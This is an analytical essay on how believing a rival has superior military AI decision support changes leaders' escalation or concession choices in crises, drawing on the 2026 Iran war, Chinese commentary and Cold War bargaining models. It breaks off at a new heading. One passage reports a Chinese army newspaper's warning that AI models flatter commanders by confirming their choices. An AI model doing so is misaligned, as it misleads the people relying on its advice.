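# How believing that a rival has better AI changes leaders' risk-taking in a crisis

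## What it means to believe a rival's AI is better

Perceived AI overmatch is a leader's belief, true or false, that a rival state's AI gives clearly better help with decisions than the leader's own. Armed forces already use AI to sort intelligence, find targets and draft plans, and governments watch each other's progress closely. The belief matters most in a confrontation that could turn into war, when a leader has to decide quickly how much danger to accept. There are equally serious arguments that it makes leaders more aggressive and that it makes them more cautious or deliberately hard to read.

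Suppose two leaders govern identical countries with identical forces, and each faces the same rival over the same disputed island. Their intelligence briefings are also identical, except that one includes a page in which analysts judge that the rival's AI assesses the situation faster, and predicts an opponent's moves more accurately, than anything the leader's own staff has. What, if anything, should the leader who receives that page do differently?

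A leader who believes a rival has better AI should expect the rival to use its ships better, and so should expect to do worse in a war, even if the rival has no more ships than before and the island is worth the same. The rival's government presumably thinks well of its own AI too, and may press harder because of it. But the belief could also calm the leader. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, note that AI that sifts crisis data well may help decision-makers tell signals from noise. A rival with a clear view is less likely to mistake a defensive move for an attack.

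Officials in Washington have read something like the AI page, but about missiles and mass production. The Pentagon's internal think tank wrote a classified "Overmatch Brief" on how China could defeat American forces around Taiwan. According to The Independent, in *Top secret US report warns American forces would be drastically outmatched*, a senior national security official turned pale on receiving it in 2021. The official's shock is much easier to observe than any effect it has on what the official recommends the next time Taiwan is in danger.

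### The vocabulary

In American military language, overmatch is an advantage the other side cannot counter. Leipold (2015), in *Innovation, technology keys to Army maintaining 'overmatch'*, quotes Lieutenant General H.R. McMaster as saying "we don't want any fair fights". The U.S. Army's 2014 Operating Concept defines overmatch more formally as applying capabilities or tactics in a way that keeps opponents from using theirs. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* also uses the term, making it a priority to deter a conflict over Taiwan, "ideally by preserving military overmatch". These documents treat overmatch as something a force has or wants, whereas perceived AI overmatch is an opponent's belief that a force has such an advantage in AI. A leader who thinks the rival is slightly ahead, but that their own staff can cope, does not hold this belief.

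AI decision support is software that gathers and interprets information, predicts an opponent's moves or proposes actions, while people make the decisions. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write that current military versions take in data of every kind, generate insights for each user, let users build their own displays, automate some of the steps that carry out a decision, give users a common picture and connect directly to older systems. Their main example is the Maven Smart System. The U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in 2020, without much success. By 2022, the corps was using it to do targeting work with 20 people that had needed 2,000 in Iraq in 2003.

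Most of the hard evidence on AI decision support comes from military headquarters, not from advising presidents. *Beyond Targeting*, for example, is about ammunition resupply and air sorties. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) treats political and strategic uses, such as predicting an adversary's moves, as a future possibility, and a controversial one because they intrude on work that calls for human insight and empathy. A leader who fears the AI advising a rival's cabinet is therefore extrapolating a long way from the AI in the rival's targeting cells, though the leader may be right.

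A crisis is a confrontation between states in which leaders see a real chance of war and little time to decide. Scholars who count crises also define them by what leaders perceive. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, record a foreign policy crisis only when a state's top decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of fighting.

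Escalation is a step that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict, or the risk of war, such as a missile strike or an order that puts missiles on alert. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) uses the RAND Corporation's idea that a conflict escalates when it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. RAND is an American research organisation. Under this definition, a state can therefore escalate without knowing it. Backing down is giving up a demand or position to end the confrontation short of war.

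Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack because it can expect to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, it rests mostly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. During the Cold War, whichever superpower attacked could expect the other to destroy it in return (Goldstein and Salib, 2025, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*). Such retaliation is possible only if enough weapons survive the first strike, and states usually protect them by hiding them.

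Researchers can't start a nuclear crisis to see what leaders do, so much of the evidence comes from wargames, exercises in which people play the decision-makers in a scripted conflict. No real forces move, but events and the players' decisions influence each other, according to the Government of Canada's *Wargaming* (2023).

### Four advantages a leader might fear

The term "better AI" is too vague to explain what a leader would fear. American officers talk about "decision dominance", which the Army's General Murray described, according to Breaking Defense, as the ability to "sense, understand, decide, act, and assess faster and more effectively than any adversary". This combines at least four advantages, which threaten different things.

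A rival with better AI may be better at finding weapons that survive by hiding, above all submarines and truck-mounted missile launchers. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes the worry that drones could watch the launchers continuously, sensors could monitor the narrow seas that submarines must cross, and algorithms could merge the results quickly enough to track targets in near real time. A leader who believes this may conclude that the country can no longer be certain of retaliating and feel pressure to strike first. Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that a rival could destroy all the launchers. By the time the attacker has sent a launcher's location to a weapon and the weapon has arrived, the launcher has probably moved, and a disarming attack would have to overcome this problem for every launcher at once.

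In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s a country with a large AI lead could afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors needed for a disarming strike. His argument is mainly about AI that makes engineering cheap rather than AI that advises leaders. It still applies to beliefs about a rival's AI, because he expects states to change their behaviour before anyone finishes building the hardware. States that merely come to think their deterrent is weakening would have reason to expand their arsenals and to rely more on launching at the first warning of attack.

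If a rival's AI can predict a leader's choices, it threatens the leader's bargaining position. In a crisis, each side knows how far it would really go, but the other side does not, and a bluff works only while the rival is unsure. A rival whose AI can estimate the point at which a leader will give in can push right up to that point and stop. There is some evidence that machines attempt this kind of reasoning. In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, three language models played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis, and they reasoned about each other's beliefs and anticipated each other's actions. They were anticipating other language models, though, and a human head of government with a divided cabinet is a different target. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions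 about people, for which good models and directly observed data are lacking. It gives "What will the enemy do?" as an example of a question that no system can answer with certainty. These limits don't help a leader who believes the rival's AI can overcome them, because a leader who expects the rival to see through a bluff will not try one.

A leader who believes that a rival's AI helps it plan better has reason to expect a worse result if fighting starts. The rival's staff can compare more options and notice an ammunition shortage before it halts an advance. This advantage is the least dramatic of the four and possibly the most relevant to ordinary bargaining, because what a state will concede depends on how well it expects to do in battle. Johnson argues more generally that a new capability affects escalation only as far as it changes what leaders expect of their adversaries in battle.

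A rival that can act faster leaves a leader less time to decide. Military writers often describe this contest in terms of the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a term from the American air force colonel John Boyd. Each side tries to complete the loop before its opponent does. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote an American admiral who wrote in March 2026 that advanced AI tools can cut processes that take hours or days to seconds. Horowitz describes how a government facing a faster rival may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that it never gets to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then give field commanders launch authority in advance, or plan to launch on warning of an attack. Trinkunas and Lin add that people under time pressure fall back on mental shortcuts, so the fear of having no time can itself make decisions worse.

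Of the four advantages, only seeing more directly threatens a hidden nuclear arsenal. Speed threatens it mainly through the people who must give the order to launch. A leader with a secure second strike could be worse than a rival at predicting and planning and still deter an all-out attack, but might lose the island.

### Telling the belief apart from its neighbours

Leaders can believe a rival's AI is better when it isn't, or fail to recognize that it is. Horowitz describes how people tend to overestimate a new technology during the early hype and can later underestimate it. He cites the American Civil War as an example of underestimation, when leading Union generals distrusted repeating rifles that already worked well and kept their soldiers on muzzle-loaders. Which system is better will matter once fighting starts, but before then leaders must decide based on what they believe.

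Not knowing how good the rival's AI is creates a different problem. If an intelligence service can confirm that the rival has put AI into its headquarters but doesn't know whether the AI works, the leader has a reason to find out, perhaps by asking through diplomats or by making a small move and watching the reaction. The leader with the AI page already believes that the rival's AI is better.

Believing that a rival's AI is better is separate from trusting one's own. A leader could trust the home system completely and still think the rival's is better, or distrust both. In 2003, operators of American Patriot missile batteries relied on the system to tell friend from foe and killed people on their own side. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the U.S. Military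 Academy with the general public, suggests that military training reduces this bias.

People who fear autonomous weapons worry that a machine will act without a human decision. The standard example is the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand". By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority down to local commanders. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the argument over such systems, whose few defenders think that guaranteed retaliation strengthens deterrence. In the AI page, by contrast, the rival's leaders make every decision, and the worry is that they will decide well. US policy also treats the two differently. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks courses of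 action for a commander. They think this is a mistake, since such software can also contribute to escalation.

### Three responses, and a test that could tell them apart

The leader with the AI page might escalate, for instance by striking before the rival's advantage takes effect. The leader might instead back down and let the island go, judging that a war against a better-advised enemy is not worth fighting. Or the leader might choose moves partly at random so that the rival's forecasts fail. It is also quite possible that the page makes no difference, and any fair test has to be able to detect this.

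The thought experiment could be run as a real one with few changes. Researchers would recruit people with experience of security decisions and randomly assign them to groups. Every group would read the same scenario, with the same forces on both sides and the same moves by the rival, and only the page about the rival's AI would differ. The treatment group would read that the rival's AI is superior, and the control group would read that the two sides' AI is roughly equal. If the control group instead read nothing about AI, a difference between the groups might come from the mention of AI rather than from the rival's superiority. A third group could read no AI page at all.

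People told that a rival has excellent AI may also assume that the rival is rich or has better missiles, and respond to that instead. The briefing should therefore describe the military balance in detail, and researchers should afterwards ask participants how strong they thought the rival's forces and AI were. Separate versions of the briefing, each covering one of the four advantages, such as surveillance or prediction, would show which ones affect participants' decisions.

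People's responses to this belief are hard to measure. If half the participants become bolder and half become equally more timid, the average does not change, and a researcher who reports only averages will miss both effects. Unpredictability cannot be detected from a single choice, because one random move looks like any other. Researchers can detect it only by having each participant choose repeatedly against an opponent who exploits patterns.

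The experiment would also need a large sample. Suppose 40 per cent of the control group order a military strike and 50 per cent of those who read the AI page do. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of that ten-point gap is about seven points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Having an 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require nearly 400 people per group, and no country could spare 800 officials with experience of a nuclear crisis. The closest test so far is the set of crisis games in *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Randomly assigned players received identical packets except for the estimate of the rival's AI. However, the estimates varied in whether the rival's AI capabilities were known, and no player was told that those capabilities were superior.

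## How leaders judge a rival's AI, and how they get it wrong

It is harder for analysts to tell a leader how good a rival's AI is than to count its missiles. Satellites can photograph missile silos, so *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) can put the number in China's northern deserts at about 320. Analysts get missiles wrong too, and between 1957 and 1961 Americans thought the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than it did. Better photographs eventually corrected that estimate, but no photograph shows how well software advises a general.

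### What makes military AI good

The quality of AI decision support depends heavily on the data, connections and user practice around the model. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources in 2024. Before Maven, analysts moved information by hand between eight or nine systems. The programme's first director, Drew Cukor, says they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data. A rival that stole the software without the data and the connections would gain little. Users also need practice. The Army corps whose 20 people matched a cell of 2,000 had got little out of Maven at first.

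A country's military AI can also be good at some tasks and bad at others. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) starts from the purge of China's high command, which has removed five of the six officers Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Officers who have seen their superiors purged have a motive to overstate their units' readiness. This would introduce errors into software that plans from readiness and logistics reports, but would largely not affect software that tracks submarines from sensor data. If Lim is right, China's AI could be good at detection and bad at planning, and an American estimate that gave it a single grade would be misleading.

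Public benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compare their models, measure almost none of this, and the top-scoring model may not be one that a rival's military can use. Until 2026 Maven's only supplier of language models was Anthropic. When the Pentagon fell out with the company over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, admitted that he could not easily switch to other companies' models, because fitting them into classified systems takes a lot of work. A foreign analyst who looked up the top-scoring American model that spring might have been studying one that Maven could not run. Lim found similar doubts about test scores in China, where articles in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), warned that narrow training data produce models with a "high score, low ability".

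### What a leader can see

Released models are the easiest evidence of a country's AI to get, because a rival's analysts can use them. But a country's armed forces may have better AI than its own companies can build, because they can use foreign models too. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train military AI. According to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, Anthropic has disclosed that an Iran-linked actor used Claude to try to target American naval forces. A company may also hold back its strongest model, so its released models make the country look weaker than it is.

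Exercises come closer to military use, but the force that runs an exercise also chooses the scenario and publishes the result. The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 comes from a series of American exercises in which no enemy was trying to corrupt the data. Company demonstrations are weaker evidence still. In 2023 Palantir, which builds Maven, showed an analyst asking an AI assistant for courses of action, but the demonstration illustrated features that were still planned. At the end of 2025, China's Central Military Commission issued regulations that warned against "fabricated training results", as Lim notes. A foreign intelligence service that intercepts a favorable Chinese exercise report may therefore be reading results that an officer invented for his superiors.

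Documents have a different weakness. Lim cites research by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who read thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and concluded that China is further along with military AI than most observers assume. They may be right, but a procurement request shows what an army wants to buy, and the army may never get the technology to work. Leaks are more fragmentary, and the people who read them also make mistakes. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) cites a CNN report that an American special operations analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The report contained the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Analysts who use such tools to assess a rival's AI could just as easily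 give their leader a confident but wrong assessment.

War is the best test of a military AI system, because an enemy is trying to make it fail. But few governments have fought with modern AI decision support, and fewer have fought against it. Rong and Hu, two officers at China's National Defense University, argue in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025) that this lack of experience makes it easy to overestimate an adversary. Hu designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They write about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with humans, but their point applies at least as well to today's systems.

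Leaders can also underestimate a rival's AI. In December 2026 Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the US Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, said that China was integrating AI into its targeting networks "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). He was speaking at a defence conference, where alarm about China is politically useful. But if he meant it, people with access to secret intelligence had underestimated China's progress.

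### Revealing a capability or hiding it

The rival's government influences these judgments by deciding how much of its AI to reveal. A capability deters only opponents who know about it, but revealing it also helps them counter it. If China learned that American software recognises a mobile missile launcher by the trucks that travel with it, China could send the trucks by another road, or send a convoy with no launcher. A government that hides a capability keeps it useful in a war but cannot use it to deter one.

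This choice is harder for AI than for a tank, because an opponent who knows what a model looks for may only have to feed it something misleading, while one who knows how thick a tank's armour is still has to build a better gun. *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (Noude, 2026) reports that two Chinese military institutes published an analysis in 2026 of the danger that AI will amplify false data.

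American commanders have mostly just hinted at their AI capabilities. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* records that Central Command's lists of the forces in its 2026 campaign against Iran left out Maven but mentioned "special capabilities we can't list here!" Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, publicly praised "advanced AI tools" without naming them, DefenseScoop noted. Such hints give an opponent little to defend against, but they are so easy to make that a government with mediocre AI can make them too.

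A hint that is easy to fake should change a careful leader's estimate of a rival's AI only a little. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival's AI is clearly better, and that a rival with such AI would hint at it 80 per cent of the time, while a rival without it would bluff 60 per cent of the time. The chance that the leader hears a true hint is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance of hearing a bluff is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. After a hint, the leader should put the chance that the rival's AI is clearly better at 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.42), or about 36 per cent. If the rival gives no hint, the estimate should fall to about 18 per cent.

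If the rival gave a demonstration instead of a hint, and a rival without good AI could fake it only 5 per cent of the time, the leader's estimate would rise to about 87 per cent. To be that convincing, the demonstration would probably have to show the system working on a real problem, with real data, while the leader's engineers watched.

A government may want its rival to overestimate or underestimate its AI. If its AI is weak, it gains when the rival overestimates that AI and concedes something. If its AI is strong, it may prefer to be underestimated, so that the rival doesn't hide its launchers better or spend more on catching up. Silence suits a government in either position, because it hides both weakness and strength. Public claims about AI are therefore weak evidence, but leaders don't always treat them that way, and their advisers may have their own reasons to pass the claims on.

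### What Chinese researchers write about American AI

Chinese military researchers seem to take American AI very seriously. Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese military and civilian studies and interviewed experts and former American officials for a New York Times article published on 23 November 2026. According to Stanciuc and Noude's summary of the article, the researchers fear that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster. China has about 620 warheads in all, while the United States has deployed roughly 1,800, so China can lose fewer before its second-strike capability is in doubt.

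Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing predicted that the United States could use AI to cut its nuclear decision-making process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Philip Reiner, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, told the Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch. If he is right, the researchers correctly expect AI to speed up the advice leaders get but mistakenly picture an automated launch.

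It is unclear how high in the Chinese government these fears reach. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that Beijing thinks AI makes its missiles much less likely to survive. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, wrote to the newspaper that the risks are a serious concern there. Both know the subject well, but neither makes decisions for the Chinese government. Noude points out that the review contains no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already find Chinese missiles, let alone mobile or hidden ones.

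China's actions are ambiguous too. It has built the desert silos, and in July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. Spreading the missiles out makes sense if the leadership fears American AI, but any country with a small arsenal has reason to do it. The Times also suggests that the fear could make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal. That response would unfold over years and would reveal little about what Xi would do a few days into a crisis over Taiwan.

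### Chinese reactions to Mythos

The Chinese reaction to one American model shows more of the path from researchers to officials. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and shared it only with selected partners, mostly large American companies. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collected and translated Chinese commentary from the following days, and few commentators openly doubted Anthropic's account. One technology blogger noted that the company would not let people use its strongest model but was telling them exactly how strong it was. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC feared that foreign companies would use Mythos to patch their systems while Chinese companies had to find the same flaws without it.

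Some of these commentators had an interest in sounding alarmed. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) quotes Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, calling Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China cannot leave in American hands alone. His company would benefit if the government agreed. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), Li, an official of a Beijing foreign-policy institute, concludes that China needs independent AI, which has long been the government's policy.

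In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not accuse anyone of using either against China, according to Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials were privately anxious about Mythos and were drafting sanctions against American AI companies in case Washington acted first.

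This is the closest the Chinese evidence comes to showing a government acting on a belief about American AI. The officials could not test Mythos themselves, so they relied on what Anthropic and others said about it. But the belief is about hacking, and nobody in these accounts worries that Mythos will give an American president good advice. A plan for sanctions is also a normal move in a trade dispute, where the risk of war is low.

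### Doubts about AI in command

Chinese military writers are also sceptical of AI, at least when it is used close to command. Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number that mention AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. The number that explicitly give the final decision to a human commander rose proportionally faster, from 45 to 153. Lim counted keywords and phrases, so these figures measure how often the newspaper uses certain language, not how well each article argues. In June 2026 the newspaper also warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users, because it worried that AI would confirm choices commanders had already made (Liu, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*).

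Doubts about AI in general should make a Chinese officer less afraid of American AI, but doubts about China's own data should have the opposite effect. PLA Daily prints many of the general doubts and discusses data bias and sampling in detail, but Lim found no article connecting the purges to false reports that might spoil China's military AI. Nothing appears in the paper without official approval, so he suspects that no editor could print one, and he does not claim to know what officers privately believe.

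Xi himself has said less. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reports that he told the Politburo in July to make more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and gradually build an "intelligent military system". He would say this whether he thought China was behind the United States in military AI or thought it was level and wanted to get ahead. The Chinese evidence therefore supports a fairly confident claim about what researchers think, a weaker one about security officials, and almost none about Xi, who would make the decisions in a crisis.

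### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the campaign let other governments observe at length how AI decision support was used in war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, then suggested which unit should strike a target and how. Commanders could use Claude inside Maven to list targets and rank them by importance. CSIS counted more than 1,000 targets on the first day, ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets.

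The head of American air force special operations said AI also cut the time for threat intelligence to reach the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving air force officer, lists this among the gains.

The rest of the record suggests that American AI is less overwhelming than a foreign leader could conclude from these numbers. On the first day of the war, an American missile killed more than 150 people, most of them children, at a girls' school in the town of Minab that military maps still showed as part of a base. Klare reports that AI's part in the error is unclear, and that officials blamed human failure to update the maps. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that nearly nine months into the war Iran was still attacking American forces, and very few oil tankers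 were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. In July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

It is unclear whether American AI changed what Iran's leaders decided. The Washington Post reported, citing sources, that Maven and Claude reduced Iran's ability to counterstrike, which concerns what Iran could do rather than what its leaders chose to do. The opening strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son replaced him, so the strikes did change who was making the decisions. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council in November that the technology raises the risks of escalation and miscalculation. Tehran evidently finds American AI useful to complain about, but we can't tell from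 his speech how Iran's commanders chose their targets.

None of these accounts contains evidence that Iranian leaders escalated, held back or gave way because they thought American AI was better than theirs. Their refusal to give in is weak evidence against the idea that such a belief makes leaders back down, because Iran was also facing two much stronger air forces, and its leaders may have thought far more about bombers than about software. The war had also already begun, and the most important decisions in a crisis come before the fighting starts.

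### Talking about AI

Governments could try to correct leaders' misjudgments of each other's AI by talking, and the United States and China have started to. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account that they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The precedent is discouraging, because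 after Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, no official talks followed, according to Noude.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, thinks people should judge the September measures as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps like those the United States and the Soviet Union took to try to reduce secrecy and avoid accidental war. She does not count them as arms control because they don't restrict anyone's AI and include no way to enforce or verify them. As confidence-building measures, they could do some good. For example, an incident channel might have helped with the Chinese ship if American officers had used it to ask Beijing about the ship before sending anyone to board it.

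The belief that a rival has better AI is harder to address, because a promise to keep humans in charge doesn't limit how well AI advises them. For the Chinese researchers in Buckley's review, the relevant limit would be an American promise not to use AI to hunt for nuclear missiles. But software that picks out missile launchers in satellite images can also pick out tanks, so China would have no obvious way to tell whether the Americans were keeping it.

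Inspectors can count a rival's missiles without learning how to defeat them, but testing its AI can reveal how to evade it. To convince China that American AI cannot find Chinese launchers, the Pentagon would have to let Chinese experts test the AI against launchers, and the test would teach them which hiding places work. The Pentagon would have even less reason to allow the test if the AI could find the launchers. China's experts would know this, so a refusal would not reassure them.

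## When the belief leads a leader to back down

The leader who has read the AI page cannot inspect the rival's software, and the rival still wants the island. The simplest argument for giving up the island is that a war against a better-advised enemy would go worse, so the leader should accept less risk of war. Cold War strategists developed a way to calculate how much less risk to accept.

### The highest risk worth running

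Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in 1959, describes a threat as a game between two players. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the victim's answer or punish it. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, so the victim has to guess whether the threat is serious. Ellsberg treats the payoffs and risks as subjective, so a belief about a rival's AI can change the game even if the belief is false.

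A threat of war between nuclear powers is especially hard to believe, because carrying it out would bring nuclear retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a solution to this problem, which Powell (2003) explains in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*. Neither government fully controls a crisis, so each can take steps that make events more likely to get out of hand. The two sides keep raising this shared risk until one finds it too high and backs down, or until war breaks out. Powell adds that leaders don't have to be reckless to do this, because they may hate every step but hate backing down more.

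A leader in this position needs to know the critical risk, the highest chance of war at which standing firm is still better than backing down. This quantity follows from Ellsberg's game, and Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing applied it to historical crises in *Conflict among Nations* (1977). Powell calls much the same thing resolve.

Let W be the value to the leader if the rival yields, B the value of backing down and C the value of war. If the leader stands firm, there is a chance p of war, and otherwise the rival yields. Standing firm is then worth (1 − p)W + pC on average, and the leader should do it if that is more than B. Rearranging gives

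p < (W − B) / (W − C)

and the right-hand side is the critical risk. The top of the fraction is how much better winning is than retreating. The bottom is how much worse war is than winning. The formula leaves out partial deals and treats the crisis as a single decision, but it is good enough to show what a belief about AI can do.

Here is an example in arbitrary units, with the same island at stake in each row.

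| What the leader believes | W | B | C | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides' AI is about equal | 10 | −10 | −40 | 20/50 = 0.40 |
| The rival's AI would make war worse | 10 | −10 | −90 | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| It would make war worse, and yielding would invite further demands | 10 | −40 | −90 | 50/100 = 0.50 |

Suppose the leader puts the chance of war at 30 per cent. With equal AI, standing firm is worth −5 on average and backing down, which means giving up the island, is worth −10, so the leader stands firm. If the rival's AI makes war worse, standing firm is worth −20 and the leader should back down. But if backing down also encourages the rival to ask for more, it is worth −40, and the leader should stand firm. This leader tolerates more risk than one who never read about the rival's AI.

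A small change in the loss from retreat reverses the answer. At a 30 per cent chance of war, the leader in the second row should stand firm if that loss is more than 20 instead of 10. A leader could easily misjudge the loss by that much.

The argument for backing down holds only if the leader thinks that the rival's better AI would make the war worse, that the rival knows this and will press its advantage, and that the leader's own country can survive the concession.

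### Whether better AI makes the war worse

How much the belief encourages a leader to back down depends on which war the leader has in mind. In a fight for the island, a rival that finds targets sooner and moves ammunition better would probably win more often and with fewer losses, so C falls. In an all-out nuclear war, C is already so low that the rival's better staff work barely affects the critical risk. If C is −1,000 in the example, the critical risk is 1.98 per cent, and lowering C by the same 50 points as before reduces it only to 1.89 per cent. A leader who fears only a nuclear exchange has almost no new reason to back down, unless the rival's AI threatens the country's ability to retaliate, and that fear may push a leader towards firing first.

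Real crises between nuclear powers mix the two, since a small war over an island could grow into a nuclear one. Standard accounts of brinkmanship mostly leave out the small war. In a later paper, Powell observes that the balance of military strength plays almost no role in these accounts, largely because they exclude it by assumption. In his revised model, a challenger can use more of its military power only by accepting more risk. In this model, the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

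*Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* also models a dispute over something that both states value but neither would deliberately start a nuclear war to keep. They might still fight over it with conventional forces, and the forces they choose affect both who wins and how likely nuclear war is.

AI decision support could change this trade-off by helping a rival's staff use their forces better. The rival might then be able to take the island with a smaller force, gaining the same military advantage with less risk of nuclear war. The defender would lose some of the protection that this risk provided. Neither model is about AI, and AI-assisted operations might be riskier for other reasons, such as speed. But if the trade-off improved for the rival, the defender's leader would have a good reason to back down even with a secure second-strike capability.

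### Whether strength or resolve decides

Scholars have argued for decades over whether the winner of a nuclear crisis is the stronger side or the side that cares more. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that once each side can destroy the other, extra weapons bring little bargaining advantage. In the formula, C is about equally terrible for both sides, so the outcome depends on what each has at stake, W − B. If Jervis is right, a leader who cares more about the island than the rival does should not give it up because of the AI page.

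Matthew Kroenig disagrees. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he compiled data on nuclear crises and found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to prevail. He, too, attributes this to resolve. The superior side expects to suffer less if the crisis ends in nuclear war, so it is willing to run more risk.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different result in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They studied more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that aimed to make another state change its behaviour, and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. They argue that such a threat works best when the challenger could take what it wants with little harm to its own interests. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory, and using them to punish another state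 would greatly harm the challenger's own interests.

Kroenig examines which side prevailed in crises between nuclear powers, while Sechser and Fuhrmann examine whether a particular kind of demand succeeded, whoever the target was. Nuclear powers have rarely confronted each other, so Kroenig's result is also sensitive to how scholars classify each crisis. Both studies compare states' actual arsenals, not leaders' beliefs about them.

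For AI, the reasoning in Sechser and Fuhrmann's paper may matter more than its result. If threats succeed when the challenger could easily take the disputed territory, software that makes conventional forces more efficient is a better tool for coercion than another hundred nuclear warheads. An AI lead could therefore matter in a crisis even if Jervis is right that nuclear superiority does not.

Greater resolve may not guarantee success. Powell's 1987 article, *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (mutually assured destruction), found inconsistencies in the common claim that the more resolute side prevails. Movsisyan (2021), in *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining*, notes that formal bargaining models routinely treat a leader's attitude to risk as fixed in advance. But a belief about a rival's AI might change that attitude as well as the payoffs.

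### What the rival believes about its own AI

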